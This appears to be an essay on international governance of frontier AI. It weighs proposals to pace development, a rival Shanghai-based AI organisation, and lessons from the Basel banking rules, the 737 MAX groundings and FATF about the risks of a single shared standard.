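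OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and says its own pause in September hurt it competitively. That is a good reason for a rule that applies to everyone. But a company that refused to join would gain more as the others slowed down, and the proposal includes nothing to offset that gain.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside companies. The law would also control the overall pace of progress and limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI. He opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for democratic countries to coordinate and then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with attention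 to how to verify them.

For countries that stay outside, Amodei relies on export controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills on the subject, including one on chip security. He also welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Each side could use a hotline to warn the other of an accident, but it doesn't commit either of them to slow down.

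How long a group of countries can slow down without falling behind depends largely on its lead. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If every American developer did the same and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Chinese developers might also slow down if they depend on copying American models' answers, and chip controls might slow them further.

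Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. A coalition of democracies with good chip controls might manage most of it alone if a year or two is enough, but would need China if it takes ten years.

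### A rival organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile helped to create an international body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to found it, including China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, and that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, said "every nation needs a seat at the table".

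Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes a proposal for an organisation of the same name with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. Xinhua's accounts of the founding agreement are much vaguer, mentioning cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" but no inspections or trade limits on outsiders. For now, a developer would gain nothing by moving into this group to escape another group's rules, nor lose anything by staying out.

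That could change if both sides built trading clubs. Suppose the United States and Europe refused AI from countries they had not certified, and the Shanghai group did the same. Alder could then choose the club with easier rules and keep that club's customers, much as shadow tankers sell oil to buyers outside Europe. A country in between, such as Indonesia, might have to give up one group's chips or the other group's models.

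The two clubs could still agree on a few dangers. Neither Washington nor Beijing would benefit from a model that helped a terrorist start a pandemic, and they could accept each other's tests for that ability while disagreeing about censorship, privacy and military use. According to Brookings (2026), the UN brought all 193 members together in Geneva in the summer of 2026 for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, while the G7 invited AI executives to its own summit in Évian. A narrow agreement on dangerous abilities would mainly need the few countries that can build frontier models.

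### When everyone follows the wrong rule

The Basel rules, an international standard for banks, show how a joint standard can go wrong. They set how much of its own money a bank must put behind each loan or investment. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American bank needed $8 for a $100 business loan, $4 for an ordinary mortgage and only $1.60 for a highly rated bundle of mortgages. The bundles were much riskier than the rules assumed. Roberta Romano, who also defended competition between the American states over company law, argued in 2014 that the common rules had encouraged banks around the world to take similar risks, so that they got into trouble together. Any country could have demanded more than the Basel minimum, but a bank that wanted to grow using little of its own money still had a reason to buy the bundles.

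Separate regulators can also catch one another's mistakes. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had approved the plane, waited until 13 March. If every country had been bound to accept the FAA's judgement, passengers elsewhere would have kept flying on the plane for longer.

Independent checks can also cause harm, depending on how many of them have to fail. Suppose five regulators each have a 10% chance of overlooking a dangerous ability, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all five overlook it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five relied on a single shared test of the same quality, both chances would be 10%. (Real regulators use similar methods, so their mistakes would overlap.)

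Separate checks work well for a medical chatbot that recommends wrong doses, because the first regulator to notice can warn the others before many people are hurt. They are riskier for a model able to help start a pandemic, because one regulator's mistaken approval could lead to a pandemic if it allowed the developer to publish the weights. A shared test would be safer, and requiring the developer to pass all five checks before publishing would be safest, but that requirement would also let any of the five governments block a harmless model.

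Companies may also capture a joint standard. OpenAI suggested measuring AI's progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and its chief scientist published the company's own results. A measure chosen by one developer may suit that developer's methods. An agreement among competitors to slow down can also protect them from new entrants. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Trager and colleagues call industry capture an ever-present concern. They would put representatives of civil society and of countries without frontier developers on the organisation's board, which might help if those members had enough experts of their own.

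Governments can use a standard for purposes it was never meant to serve. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law, which it justified partly by FATF's requirements, that let the interior ministry suspend charity leaders under prosecution for terrorism. Human rights groups objected that Turkish prosecutors used terrorism charges against peaceful critics. FATF revised its recommendation on charities in 2023 to discourage such misuse. An AI standard that required identity checks on users could give a government a similar excuse to watch its opponents.

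FATF has also never grey-listed a G7 country, although its own 2016 review gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns a company. The certification plan could be just as uneven. Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because exporting countries would still apply other tests, often geopolitical ones. A country could therefore adopt every rule and still not get the chips, so it would have less reason to join.

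Automatic enforcement would add to all these problems, because members would have to act together to stop enforcing any rule, even a bad one. With every important market inside the agreement, no developer could work under different rules and show that those rules were safer or cheaper.

### Keeping some variety

The usual compromise is a minimum standard that countries may exceed. Amodei wants the same arrangement within the United States, where he thinks a federal law should let states go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier AI, but would let Congress override state rules on more ordinary matters such as content labels. Illinois could then keep its compulsory audits, and Congress could later compare the results with those in states without audits.

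A floor of this kind lets countries experiment only with stricter rules. If the floor itself requires a useless test, no country may try dropping it. Romano suggested a remedy for the Basel rules that could work here. A country could depart from the common rule if it explained its alternative to the other members, who would watch the effects and review the permission regularly. For example, a country might let developers replace a slow paperwork review with unannounced inspections. Members would have to be much more reluctant to approve departures from rules on biological risks, because they could not wait for an attack to find out whether the experiment had failed.

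The floor could also specify a result, such as strong evidence that a model won't help an untrained person make a pathogen, and let each country choose its own tests. Countries would then learn from one another's methods, but a lenient country could meet the standard with an easy test, so someone would need to compare the results. The FAA's separate assessments play a similar role in aviation.

Two further provisions would limit the damage from a bad standard. The thresholds and tests could expire after two years unless members renewed them, so a country that wanted to correct a mistake would not have to persuade all the others to repeal the standard. Each member could also keep the right to suspend a model on its own territory even after the others had approved it, as China did when it grounded the 737 MAX.
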